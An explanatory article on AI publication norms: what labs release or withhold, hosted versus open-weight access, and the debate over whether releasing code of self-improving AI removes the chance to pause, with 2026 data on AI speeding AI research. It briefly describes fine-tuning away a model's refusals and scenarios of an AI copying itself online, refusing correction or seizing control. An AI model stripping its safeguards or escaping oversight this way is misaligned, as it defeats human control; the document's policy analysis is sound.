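# Publication norms in AI research and the risks of releasing source code for powerful systems

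## What an AI developer can publish or withhold

Publication norms in AI research are the shared expectations about what researchers publish, when, and after what review. Researchers have long been expected to present their papers at public conferences, and often to release their code as well. Since the late 2000s, people have argued over whether they should do the same with very powerful systems. Some think that releasing or leaking the code of an AI able to improve itself would take away everyone's chance to proceed slowly. Others are more afraid of what large companies and government agencies would do with such a system if they built it in secret.

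The dispute is easiest to follow from the position of a single laboratory. Its researchers have built a system clearly more capable than anything its rivals have, and its managers must decide what leaves the building. They could let out any of the following without the rest:

- the fact that something works, with or without a demonstration
- a description of the method, usually in a paper
- the source code, meaning the human-readable program text that trains or runs the system
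- the training data
- the weights, which are the numbers a model has learned in training (whoever has them and enough hardware can run the model)
- safety methods, such as ways of getting a model to refuse dangerous requests
- test results, including the embarrassing ones
- the organisation's goals, plans and forecasts

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered different kinds of openness largely one at a time. He thought sharing safety methods was plainly good as long as it did not reveal much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals. He had mixed views on openness about capabilities, since it would help society prepare but might make rivals race harder. His main doubts were about sharing source code and scientific insights.

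In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) drew a similar line between technical and strategic information, and also proposed dividing the code. A developer could publish the objective function, which specifies the system's goal, and withhold the code that does the optimising. The public could then check the goal without being able to build the system. The proposal fits present language models poorly, because no short piece of code specifies what such a model will pursue. Its behaviour comes from the data and repeated rounds of training.

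### What each disclosure saves an imitator

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, ranked technical disclosures by how much they speed up everyone else's work. A result kept quietly inside the organisation ranks lowest, followed by a public announcement with a demonstration, a paper explaining the method, the code, and finally the trained model. He complained that prestige rises in the same order, so researchers earn status and salaries by using up time that everyone shares.

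If a developer keeps a result secret, rivals gain nothing from it until someone talks or changes jobs. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns as an important route by which ideas spread. If the developer announces the result, rivals learn that it is possible. They still have to work out how to achieve it, but their managers can fund the search with some confidence that a method exists.

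An imitator can learn from a paper which method to try, but is still far from having a working system. Krakovna pointed out that a neural network's results can be hard to reproduce from the paper alone, because they depend on differences between computers and on hyperparameters, the settings that developers tune by trial and error. Code removes much of that guesswork, but it may still be useless by itself. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) noted in *Beyond Release* that outsiders mostly cannot run code that depends on the developer's private software libraries. Even with complete code, an imitator has to gather the data and pay for the training run.

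Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it, and needs only the hardware to run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Training data has no rung of its own on the ladder and is hard to place. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, listed data among the components that help outsiders analyse a model's risks, and technical papers, training code and configuration settings among those that help them replicate the model. She added that the two groups overlap, since replicating the same model requires all of its original training data. A developer that publishes its data to help auditors therefore also helps people who want to copy the model.

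In 2019, when AI research was more open than it is now, Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers or laboratories always published fully runnable systems. They often left out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

### Why "source code" once meant nearly the whole system

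Much of the older argument concerns source code alone. In the 2000s, writers who imagined human-level AI often pictured a program whose intelligence lay in its design, with little role for learned numbers. A small team might write it, and a large enough computer might run it. Two further ideas made the code important. A self-improving AI does the research or programming that makes it, or its successor, more capable. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. If both were realistic, anyone who obtained the code could potentially also obtain the far more capable systems it would develop into.

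In 2016, Krakovna wrote that if a developer released all the code needed to run an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that equals people at nearly all intellectual tasks), anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it would be difficult to shut the program down or stop it from copying itself across the internet. Bostrom put more emphasis on computing power and data. He argued that unequal access to them would be the main remaining source of differences in performance among developers who share the same code.

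Computing power and data now account for most of the cost of a leading system. A developer writes a training program and runs it over a vast body of data on thousands of chips to produce weights, which contain the system's abilities. Someone who copies the weights can skip this very expensive process, which they would still have to carry out if they had only the code.

Running the weights takes hardware too, though far less of it. Solaiman's group worked out the bill for two large open models as of early 2025:

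| Model | Chips needed to run it | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), compressed to 8-bit numbers | 8 Nvidia H100 | $200,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, original 16-bit numbers and longest inputs | 12 Nvidia H100 | $300,000 |
| DeepSeek v3 (DeepSeek) | 8 Nvidia H200 | $256,000 |

Servers, electricity and maintenance add to the cost. Sums of this size keep most individuals from owning the equipment, but they would not stop a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group. Renting machines is often easier than buying them, and small models derived from DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer.

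When an older text warns against releasing source code, the nearest equivalent today is usually releasing the weights. But for a government or a large company with its own data centres, the training code and unpublished methods may be more useful than any one model's weights, because they also help build the next model. The training code is also what a self-improving AI would be working on.

### Forms of access, and why a release is final

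Whittlestone and Ovadya split a release decision into content (what is released), timing and distribution (who gets it). Distribution of a trained model can range from nobody to everybody. Hosted access is in between, since people can use the model on the developer's computers without receiving its weights. An open release lets anyone download, run and change the code or weights.

A developer can offer one model in two forms at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both as the same underlying model. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

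| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Chosen partners | Use the model on the developer's conditions | Select users, watch use, withdraw access | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted access | Send requests through an app or their own software | Watch use, update safeguards, cut users off | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
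| Open release | Download, run and change the model | Enforce a licence, if it can find the violators | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |

In a staged release, the developer starts with weaker versions or a few users and widens access over time, as OpenAI did over nine months in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. The intervals give the developer time to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Solaiman noted that substantial research of this kind takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

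Most AI models that people call open source are only "open weights", meaning that anyone can download and run them. In *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from "open source", which means releasing the weights together with the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

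These forms differ most in what a developer can do after a mistake. With hosted access, the developer can correct a fault for every user at once, block a suspicious account or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded a file, the developer cannot delete their copies or make them install a corrected version. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they host, and the *International AI Safety Report* treats this as a significant barrier for casual malicious users. A motivated person can still find the file on another site or get it from someone who saved it.

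The safeguards inside a downloaded model are also easier to remove. A user can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, until it stops refusing harmful requests. The *gpt oss model card* for OpenAI's August 2025 open-weight models warns that determined attackers could do this after release, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Letting only approved people download the file helps somewhat, but Solaiman considered it an unreliable technical barrier because recipients can pass the file on.

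A developer can delay publishing a model's weights or a paper, but it cannot take either back once published. This is a reason to wait, though waiting also keeps outside researchers from looking for dangerous flaws they might have found. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

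### Ordinary reasons for openness and secrecy

Most reasons for sharing AI research are unrelated to catastrophe. Publishing lets other groups check a result by rerunning the experiment, and build on it if it holds up. Whittlestone and Ovadya described strong support for openness in the field, where researchers had protested when *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched as a closed-access journal, and many leading conferences were moving towards open review and demanding code and data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists several practical advantages of open weights. Users can run a model privately, without sending data to its maker, and can rely on a version that the maker cannot alter or withdraw.

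Openness also helps a laboratory to hire. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, Bostrom wrote, because publications build their reputation with peers and future employers. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. If a laboratory forbids publication, its managers also lose a chance to measure its research against outside standards.

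A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a commercial reason to keep its details a trade secret, so that competitors cannot copy it for free. Bostrom discusses an old economic argument, which he traces to Joseph Schumpeter, that temporary monopoly profits pay for innovation, so forcing everyone to share could slow research. He took the argument seriously but did not find it decisive. Copying takes time and effort, and the originator of a published idea may still have a head start. Solaiman mentions intellectual property, consent and privacy as reasons for withholding training data.

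Commercial concerns can also limit open releases. Lambert (2026) reported in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that the licence for Meta's downloadable model Muse Spark Open requires a separate agreement from any company that deploys it and makes more than $20 million a month.

A company can have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold a model. When it cites the danger of misuse, outsiders have little way of telling which motive was decisive. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions partly so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

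In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models and sell hosted access to them. Meta does some of both: in October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a few days after unveiling the stronger Muse Wonder models, which it keeps closed. The most capable downloadable models come from Chinese companies, and the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

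## The argument that released code removes the chance to go slowly

People who want developers to keep the code of a very powerful AI to themselves usually argue from time. Suppose a laboratory has built an AI that can improve itself, and its engineers do not yet know how to make it safe. While nobody else has the system, they can leave it switched off, or run it under tight limits, for as long as their lead over other developers lasts. After a release or a leak, other people can run it without asking them. The argument has five premises:

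1. The system becomes more powerful when someone gives it more hardware or removes its limits.
2. Its builders need time to make it safe after it first works.
3. Waiting helps only if nobody else can run the system in the meantime.
4. Among many holders, someone will not wait.
5. Nobody can undo a release.

If all five hold, a laboratory that releases its code too early lets the least careful person or group with the code decide when everyone proceeds. They need not be malicious, since someone who sincerely thinks the danger is exaggerated would have the same effect.

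The argument applies to releasing the code of a system that is dangerous at full strength, during the months or years before anyone can run it safely. The release would take away the laboratory's ability to stop or slow down for safety work without someone else going ahead. Releasing a weak model, or a strong one whose makers have already solved the safety problem, would not take away that ability, so the argument does not imply that all AI research should be secret.

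### Where the argument came from

By about 2010, people debating AI online were already warning against sharing the code of a nearly finished AGI. Sharing it, they argued, would replace a single launch decision with many separate ones, and the hastiest party would launch first.

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI, and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything it developed would be available to everyone. Within days, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do and so wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair, because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good. He argued that open publication removes this advantage. Dr.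 Good works out the principles and builds nothing dangerous, but posts the findings online, where Dr. Amoral can take them and run them on a supercomputer.

Alexander also told a fable about the 1920s. Some elites fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they design a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. When the bomb malfunctions, it usually destroys a hemisphere. The fable assumes that the device is easy to build and that mistakes with it are fatal, and Alexander knew that AI might not be like this. He accepted that if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, openness has a real benefit, since nobody can gain too much power by owning the only AI. He objected to risking extinction for that benefit.

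On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email that linked to the post, and Ilya Sutskever, one of his OpenAI co-founders, replied the same morning. Sutskever fairly summarised the post's worry that, if a fast takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He did not dispute it. He wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", so within a month of OpenAI's launch at least two founders had privately agreed that it should later share less. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during its legal dispute with Musk.

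Bostrom distinguished two things that a leader loses in a close race. One is the ability to pause. He supposed that a method of control takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. A team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that one will proceed without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

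Releasing code also makes it harder to use safety measures that reduce performance. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A rival who has the same code and skips the safety measures could match the developer's speed with a hundredth of the hardware. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to find a better method or reach an agreement with others.

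Bostrom thought the option to pause mattered most if engineers can't invent or install some part of the control method until the system is highly developed. The argument is weakest where it assumes that safety work must come late. If researchers can prepare general methods beforehand, the builders may need little extra time at the end, and a short lead over competitors would be enough.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), drafted in 2017, describes what an AGI project would need in order to be trustworthy. In the discussion under it, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger quoted a strategy summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had shared in 2017. The summary required a project with strong security, a lead large enough to spend substantial time on safety, and research closure, which is the ability to keep results within a trusted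 group instead of releasing them by default. But MIRI did not expect developers to make most kinds of AGI safe after the fact without delays of several years. On that estimate, a lead of six or nine months would be far too short, whatever the developer published.

In 2021 Yudkowsky described how he expected things to go wrong with a system that its holder can strengthen by adding computing power. In his scenario, there is an extended period in which nobody can safely turn the system up very far. Three countries' intelligence services steal the code. Two sensibly leave it alone, but the third passes it to several companies. He thought that even if the first three groups with the code restrained themselves, the fourth would not. He doubted that a company could prevent this if 150 of its employees knew the ideas and every system administrator could access the code. He also feared that the prospect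 of theft would make the builders hurry.

Bostrom worried less than Yudkowsky about ordinary publication shortening the time left before AGI. He expected a little more openness to speed up progress only modestly, and was more concerned that it would narrow the gap between competitors as they neared AGI.

### How the number of holders changes the odds

The number of holders worries people because each additional holder raises the chance that someone will run the system without safeguards. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that all *n* holders refrain is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for one holder and passes 50% at fourteen. To keep the total at 5% with a hundred holders, each holder's chance of going ahead would have to be roughly 1 in 1,950, about a hundredth of the original 5%.

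Real holders would not decide independently. They would read the same warnings and see the same test results. Suppose there is an even chance that the danger becomes so obvious that nobody runs the system, and otherwise each holder has a 10% chance of doing so. The average for any one holder is still 5%, but the totals differ:

| Number of holders | Chance that at least one goes ahead, if they decide independently | The same, if an obvious danger would stop them all |
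|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Shared evidence therefore limits the risk, and clear public proof of danger would be very valuable. But holders may also raise the risk by influencing one another to run the system. A government that would otherwise leave it alone might run it after hearing that a rival government is about to.

The 5% figure also leaves out differences between holders. Among a hundred holders, one enthusiast who is nearly certain to press ahead matters more than the other ninety-nine, and thieves are unlikely to be as cautious as the average laboratory. But many people who download a file could never afford to run it at a dangerous scale, so they hardly count as holders.

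The calculation also leaves out duration. If a single careful developer has a 5% chance of a lapse each year, the chance of at least one lapse in ten years is also 40%. Keeping the code secret gives the developer more time, but it still has to finish the safety work before it has a lapse of its own.

### How a release uses up a lead

The second calculation is of lead time, which is how long the leading developer can wait before another developer reaches the same capability. A developer that is nine months ahead and needs six months for safety work can finish with three months to spare. If it releases the code and weights, a rival no longer has to do the research, and the lead shrinks to the time the rival needs to get hardware.

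| Time the rival needs to get hardware | Leader's position after six months of safety work |
|---|---|
| 1 week | Nearly 6 months too late |
| 3 months | 3 months too late |
| 8 months | 2 months to spare |
| 9 months | 3 months to spare, as before the release |

A rival belongs in the top row if it already owns a large data centre, and lower down if it must order chips and find a power supply. If the developer releases only the training code, the rival must also spend time gathering data and training the model, so the developer keeps more of its lead.

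Releasing code removes the chance to go slowly only if the leading developer was far enough ahead to have that chance. A developer four months ahead cannot finish six months of safety work before its rival catches up, even in complete secrecy. The best downloadable model is now about three months behind the best closed ones. If the gaps between the leading developers are no longer than that, none of them could take a six-month pause without an agreement with the others. Public releases are only a rough guide to these gaps, though, because developers may hold stronger models back.

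Openness could also shorten the safety work. Bostrom thought outsiders might help more with safety than with capability, because builders get plenty of objective feedback about whether an AI works but much less about whether it is safe, and so can more easily fool themselves about its safety. In the example, a full release would be worthwhile only if outside help cut the safety work from six months to less than the time a rival needs to get hardware. A developer could get some of the same help with less risk by admitting selected researchers, which is close to the partial openness that Bostrom favoured.

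### Gradual progress

Alexander's argument relied on a fast, or "hard", takeoff. His main evidence was that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. Once researchers understand the basic principles, perhaps with a system about as capable as a cow, most of the remaining work might be simulating more neurons. Tests on that system would then reveal little about its far more capable successor. Google can correct its maps when they send drivers towards a cliff, but an AI more capable than its makers might not accept correction.

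Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted open source AI and a public that would not tolerate large secret projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The winner of the race would already be using those resources fairly efficiently, so neither the hardware nor the efficiency could suddenly increase many times over. The AI would also need knowledge, which it could gain only by interacting with the world, and that would take time.

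Hibbard argued from biology, noting that the network diameter (roughly, how many links separate one part from another) stays at about 2.6 across mammal brains that differ in volume by a factor of ten thousand. Larger brains keep it there by having more connections per neuron. If AI works in a similar way, a system with ten times as many artificial neurons would need more than ten times as many connections, which would make rapid growth harder.

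Neither comparison with animals is strong evidence about software. As Alexander pointed out, brains had to fit into skulls and be fed. Software, unlike an animal, can also be copied onto another thousand machines. Hibbard was right that leading systems would need enormous resources, but he had less reason to assume that the first human-level system could not be made much more efficient, particularly if it could help with the research.

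Gradual progress would weaken the argument but not defeat it. If a released system improves over years, people have a chance to notice trouble in one place and respond before it spreads, so a single careless run need not be fatal. But a careful leader would still lose the time it wanted for safety work. If AI improves steadily while making it safe is slow and difficult, the leader would have to either rush its tests or watch less careful users of its own code pull ahead.

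Alexander acknowledged that a sudden takeoff with an easily controlled AI would be dangerous for a different reason. Whoever ran the system could become more powerful than a government before anyone reacted. He thought this was also a reason not to give the research to everyone, though people who fear the developer itself draw the opposite conclusion.

### Hardware and detection

Hibbard thought the need for computing power was also a safeguard. Dr. Amoral could download the code, but would need a huge installation to run it, and the AI's dealings with the world would be hard to hide. Governments would have public support to find and stop such a project, and could use other AI systems to search for it.

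Oversight of computing hardware works better for released code than for released weights. Someone who has only the code must still train the model, and few institutions could repeat a large training run unnoticed. Once the weights are released, a large open model can run on eight or twelve chips, and no government could reliably find every room that holds that many.

However, running one copy may not be enough to do much harm. The argument's first premise is that the system becomes more powerful with more hardware, so a holder might need a great deal of it to be dangerous. The strength of Hibbard's reply depends on how much. Governments can watch the few places that have tens of thousands of chips, but if a few dozen are enough, a release puts the system beyond their control.

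Hibbard's safeguard also requires governments to enforce it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, governments do the stealing, through their intelligence services, and have their own data centres. Public opinion can't restrain a secret state programme until the public hears about it.

A developer with more hardware than its rivals would keep some protection after releasing its code. With a hundred times their hardware, it could publish everything and still run a safe system as fast as their unsafe ones, even if the safe system ran a hundred times slower on the same hardware, as in Bostrom's example. But it would have no such protection against a rival with similar hardware, and several of the largest companies and governments could have that much.

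### Whether the leader would be careful and would wait

The argument assumes that the developer in the lead is the careful one, Dr. Good. Hibbard asked how anyone could know this. He did not think humanity should trust its fate to any organisation that builds AI in secret, and he wanted public scrutiny to make people who claimed to be careful act carefully.

His objection changes the calculation about holders. If the leader has a 5% chance of running the system unsafely, giving it to nine others with the same chance raises the total risk from 5% to 40%. If the leader's chance is 50%, giving it to the same nine holders raises the total from 50% to 68%. The release still makes things worse, but secrecy prevents about half as much risk as in the first case, and most of the risk now comes from the leading laboratory.

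Alexander was unsure that Dr. Good was winning. At the end of his post, he said he had the impression from talking to people in the field that several teams were rushing ahead with little regard for safety. He wondered whether OpenAI's openness was a desperate attempt to get help from outside researchers and catch up.

A careful leader might also fail to use the time its lead provides. In September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at the same time set out the dangers, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. On one reading, this supports Bostrom, because people at a leading company may want to slow down but feel unable to do it alone while the race is close. A less charitable reading is that the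 company would find reasons to continue however large its lead. Pachocki's appeal fits both readings because OpenAI has close competitors. Only the behaviour of a developer with a long and secure lead could show which is right.

Extra time is also of little use without a plan for it. When someone suggested in the 2021 discussion that public fear might slow AI research, Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for if everyone died at the end of it. He considered the technical problem the main one and did not know how to solve it even with a two-year lead. He still wanted secrecy, so that a careful project could use an unexpected breakthrough in safety. The option to pause is therefore most useful to someone who thinks the safety problem would take months to solve, since a solution that took days would not require a pause and one that took decades would take longer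 than one company's lead would last.

### When a developer should stop publishing

Sutskever's answer was to publish now and stop later. Bostrom saw some merit in this. If dangerous AI is still far off, whatever researchers publish today will have spread widely by the final stage of the race anyway. Openness now would then have little effect on how closely matched the competitors are at that stage, and society could enjoy its benefits in the meantime.

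Yudkowsky thought a developer that waited for clear signs of AGI would stop publishing too late. By then nearly all the necessary ideas would be public, and another group might need only three more months to finish. He wanted laboratories to let researchers keep discoveries private well before that point, without losing pay or promotion. The disagreement is partly about how much of an advanced system comes from a long accumulation of published ideas. A developer can protect its lead by withholding the last few steps only if those steps are difficult, since otherwise it has already given most of the lead away.

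A plan to close later has two further problems. Bostrom pointed out that if a developer is free to stop sharing, its present openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Reversing the policy may also be difficult, because an open laboratory has hired people who expect to publish and cannot recover what they have already posted. A closed laboratory can publish its archive quickly. Bostrom observed that if closing is harder than opening, a developer that starts out open gives up an option it would have kept by starting closed.

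A release is permanent, but this is less alarming if the released system loses its value over time, as it may. People still have the weights of models from several years ago, but few developers would need them to keep up. A system that could improve itself after release might not lose its value in this way, since anyone who had the old version could use it to build newer ones.

### How far AI already does AI research

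Current AI systems become more useful with more hardware because their owners can run more copies or let each copy work on a problem for longer. This does not change the weights, so it is not self-improvement.

Jeff Clune, an AI researcher, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, one of the companies now trying to build AI systems that improve themselves. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he takes the danger seriously but thinks self-improving AI is inevitable and its likely benefits, such as cures for diseases, outweigh its risks. He also expects it to help with safety. He and his colleagues have worked on methods that automatically search for a model's unexpected abilities and failures so that developers can correct them. If he is right that someone will build such systems anyway, one developer's restraint can only delay them. But Clune is defending the decision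 to build them, and a person could accept everything he says and still want to keep the code private until the safety work is done.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, AI agents at the company completed 46% of assigned research tasks without help, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top of the range at $23,000.

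Those bills support the view that hardware would limit what many holders could do. At the median rate, one researcher would use about $600,000 of AI in 250 working days. The figure includes the seller's margin, so a group with its own chips would pay less. Even so, someone who downloaded an equally capable model could not copy OpenAI's way of working on a few machines, although a large rival could copy it with more hardware.

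METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured the length of the tasks that models succeed at half the time, based on how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months for mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

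Models do less well when the work requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures drawn mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models. Choosing a research direction gives no such quick feedback. Someone who obtained today's best model would get a fast and tireless research assistant, but would still need capable people to decide what it should work on.

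Even so, AI may already be speeding up an entire laboratory's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase, and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

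Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is a doubling of the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, the company said it might imminently meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Doubling the pace is far from a fast takeoff, because a year's progress would still take six months. Her extrapolation requires each improvement to speed up the next, and METR's results on judgement are one reason to doubt that this will continue smoothly.

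If AI doubles the pace of development for everyone, the developer's nine-month lead shrinks to four and a half months, which is too short for six months of safety work even without a release. If AI doubles the speed of safety research too, the work takes three months and fits with six weeks to spare, but the parts that need human judgement may not speed up as much. If only the leader has the faster tools, its lead grows until it releases the model that provides them.

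Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence for the doubling. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on the missing material. METR thought much of that material could be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Concern about lead time makes self-improvement important to measure, but it has also kept most of the measurements private.

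## The argument against secret development by companies and governments

Opponents of secrecy object that while one laboratory is ahead, a few managers or officials have sole use of a very powerful system. In the pause argument, the laboratory uses this time for safety work, but if these people work in secret, nobody else can tell how they are using the system.

### AI designers as everyone's agents

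Hibbard developed this worry in *Open Source AI* (2008), eight years before his reply to Alexander. People leave many important decisions to experts who act as their agents, as voters do with legislators and shareholders with directors. Agents can always serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is transparency, which lets the people they represent see what they decide and in what circumstances. Hibbard argued that the designers of superhuman AI, and the executives and officials who control its funding, act for all of humanity whether they like it or not. Neither the law nor public opinion treated them as agents, so they might feel no duty to anyone. Even those who accepted the duty would face an intense temptation to serve themselves. He wanted the law to recognise them as humanity's agents, and thought that preventing corruption would then require an open source design.

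Hibbard also thought that machines able to do every job better than people would make their owners very rich and leave most others with no way to earn a living. He thought people should worry about a small group using AI to rule everyone else, as well as the more commonly described danger of a conflict between AI and humanity.

The comparison with agents supports inspecting a laboratory's work more clearly than it supports releasing the source code. Shareholders can have a company's accounts audited without each getting the right to spend its money, and the public could demand to know what a laboratory is building without receiving a copy. But if only a few inspectors see the evidence, they too are agents whom nobody can check.

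Hibbard's second argument was that open publication lets more people find errors in a design. Yudkowsky hoped at the time for an AI design that would provably stay friendly to humans as it changed itself. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible, because an AI carries out its intentions in the physical world, where nobody can prove what it will achieve. He thought the next best protection was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if someone produced a proof, it would have to be published openly for mathematicians to find its mistakes.

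This argument is weaker for language models, because people who read the training code still have to test the trained model to see how it behaves. Hosted access allows some of that testing and open weights allow much more, but open weights also let other people run the model before testers have found its flaws.

Defenders of secrecy often point to nuclear and biological weapons, and Hibbard agreed that humanity had arguably benefited from keeping their details secret. But he thought they were a poor precedent for AI because a ruling group has reasons not to use them. If it did, it would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy. A group that used AI selfishly would suffer neither loss and would become more powerful. It could also use the AI to prevent anyone else from building one.

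Hibbard's point about incentives is persuasive, and it makes the restraint of nuclear powers weak evidence about how the owners of AI would behave. But it does not show that spreading AI is safe, since some people would want to use it as a weapon. A careful leader might also need the power to block other projects to stop a reckless one.

Hibbard knew that malicious or incompetent people could use open code. He expected benign people to outcompete them, because AI would probably appear first in a liberal democracy and democratic governments controlled more technology than any other institution. He also asked how the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, meant to enforce the strict constraints it wanted on AI if its longtime leader had contempt for politics. He asked whether it planned to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react, a question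 that anyone who trusts a small secret project has to answer.

Hibbard's own experience with open source was good. In 1989 he released Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions, and none of his fears about releasing it came true. He called this anecdotal, and nobody could have done much harm with Vis5D.

### Whether open development makes better AI

Hibbard joined the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others in an article linked to a petition for transparent AI development. The idea of giving AGI code to the general public alarmed many commenters. In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel (2016) partly agreed with them, conceding that any particular AGI system might be safer with a chosen group than in general circulation. That would depend on how good the group really was, how many capable but irresponsible people there were, how much hardware the system needed, and whether everyone else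 would start a fight over being shut out.

But Goertzel expected people working in the open to build a better system, whereas his critics imagined the same system in different hands. More kinds of people would work on it, including academics and hobbyists who would look after parts that no company's business depended on. Commercial goals, even harmless ones, also narrow researchers' attention and lead them to overlook promising directions and risks.

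Goertzel weighed three dangers. A malicious group might get an AGI, a well-meaning group might make a mistake with one, or a group with narrow commercial or military aims might do so. Openness seems to make the first danger more likely, but Goertzel suspected that secrecy made the other two more likely, especially the last. He added that the public might see a company's AGI as a tool for manipulating them, and that hackers might attack it.

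Goertzel agreed with Hibbard that a lot depends on how AGI arrives. If it comes from a fairly simple trick, there is a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, if one trusts the people keeping it. If it develops from many components over years, employees will carry the secrets to other companies anyway. Present systems are closer to the second case, since large teams build them from many separate improvements.

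Ten years later, there is little evidence that open development produces better systems. The most capable models belong to companies that keep their weights private. Downloadable models are a poor test of Goertzel's idea, though, because the companies that make them usually develop them in private and publish only the weights, so outsiders have little chance to contribute before the model is finished.

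In an online debate of about 2010, one participant said that secret projects should be left to bodies like the US National Security Agency. The participant feared that secrecy would probably let an organisation with dubious values get far ahead of everyone else. An opponent replied that if only well-meaning people publish, others can use the published work and keep their own secret. The first participant answered that sharing requires a sacrifice and is therefore a credible sign of good intentions. The participant added that people who share can recognise and help one another, while a secretive group gets no help.

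That answer works for groups that need outside help. An intelligence agency with a large budget can hire its own experts and download public code. Openness might keep the NSA from being the only organisation with an advanced AI, but the agency could still have one.

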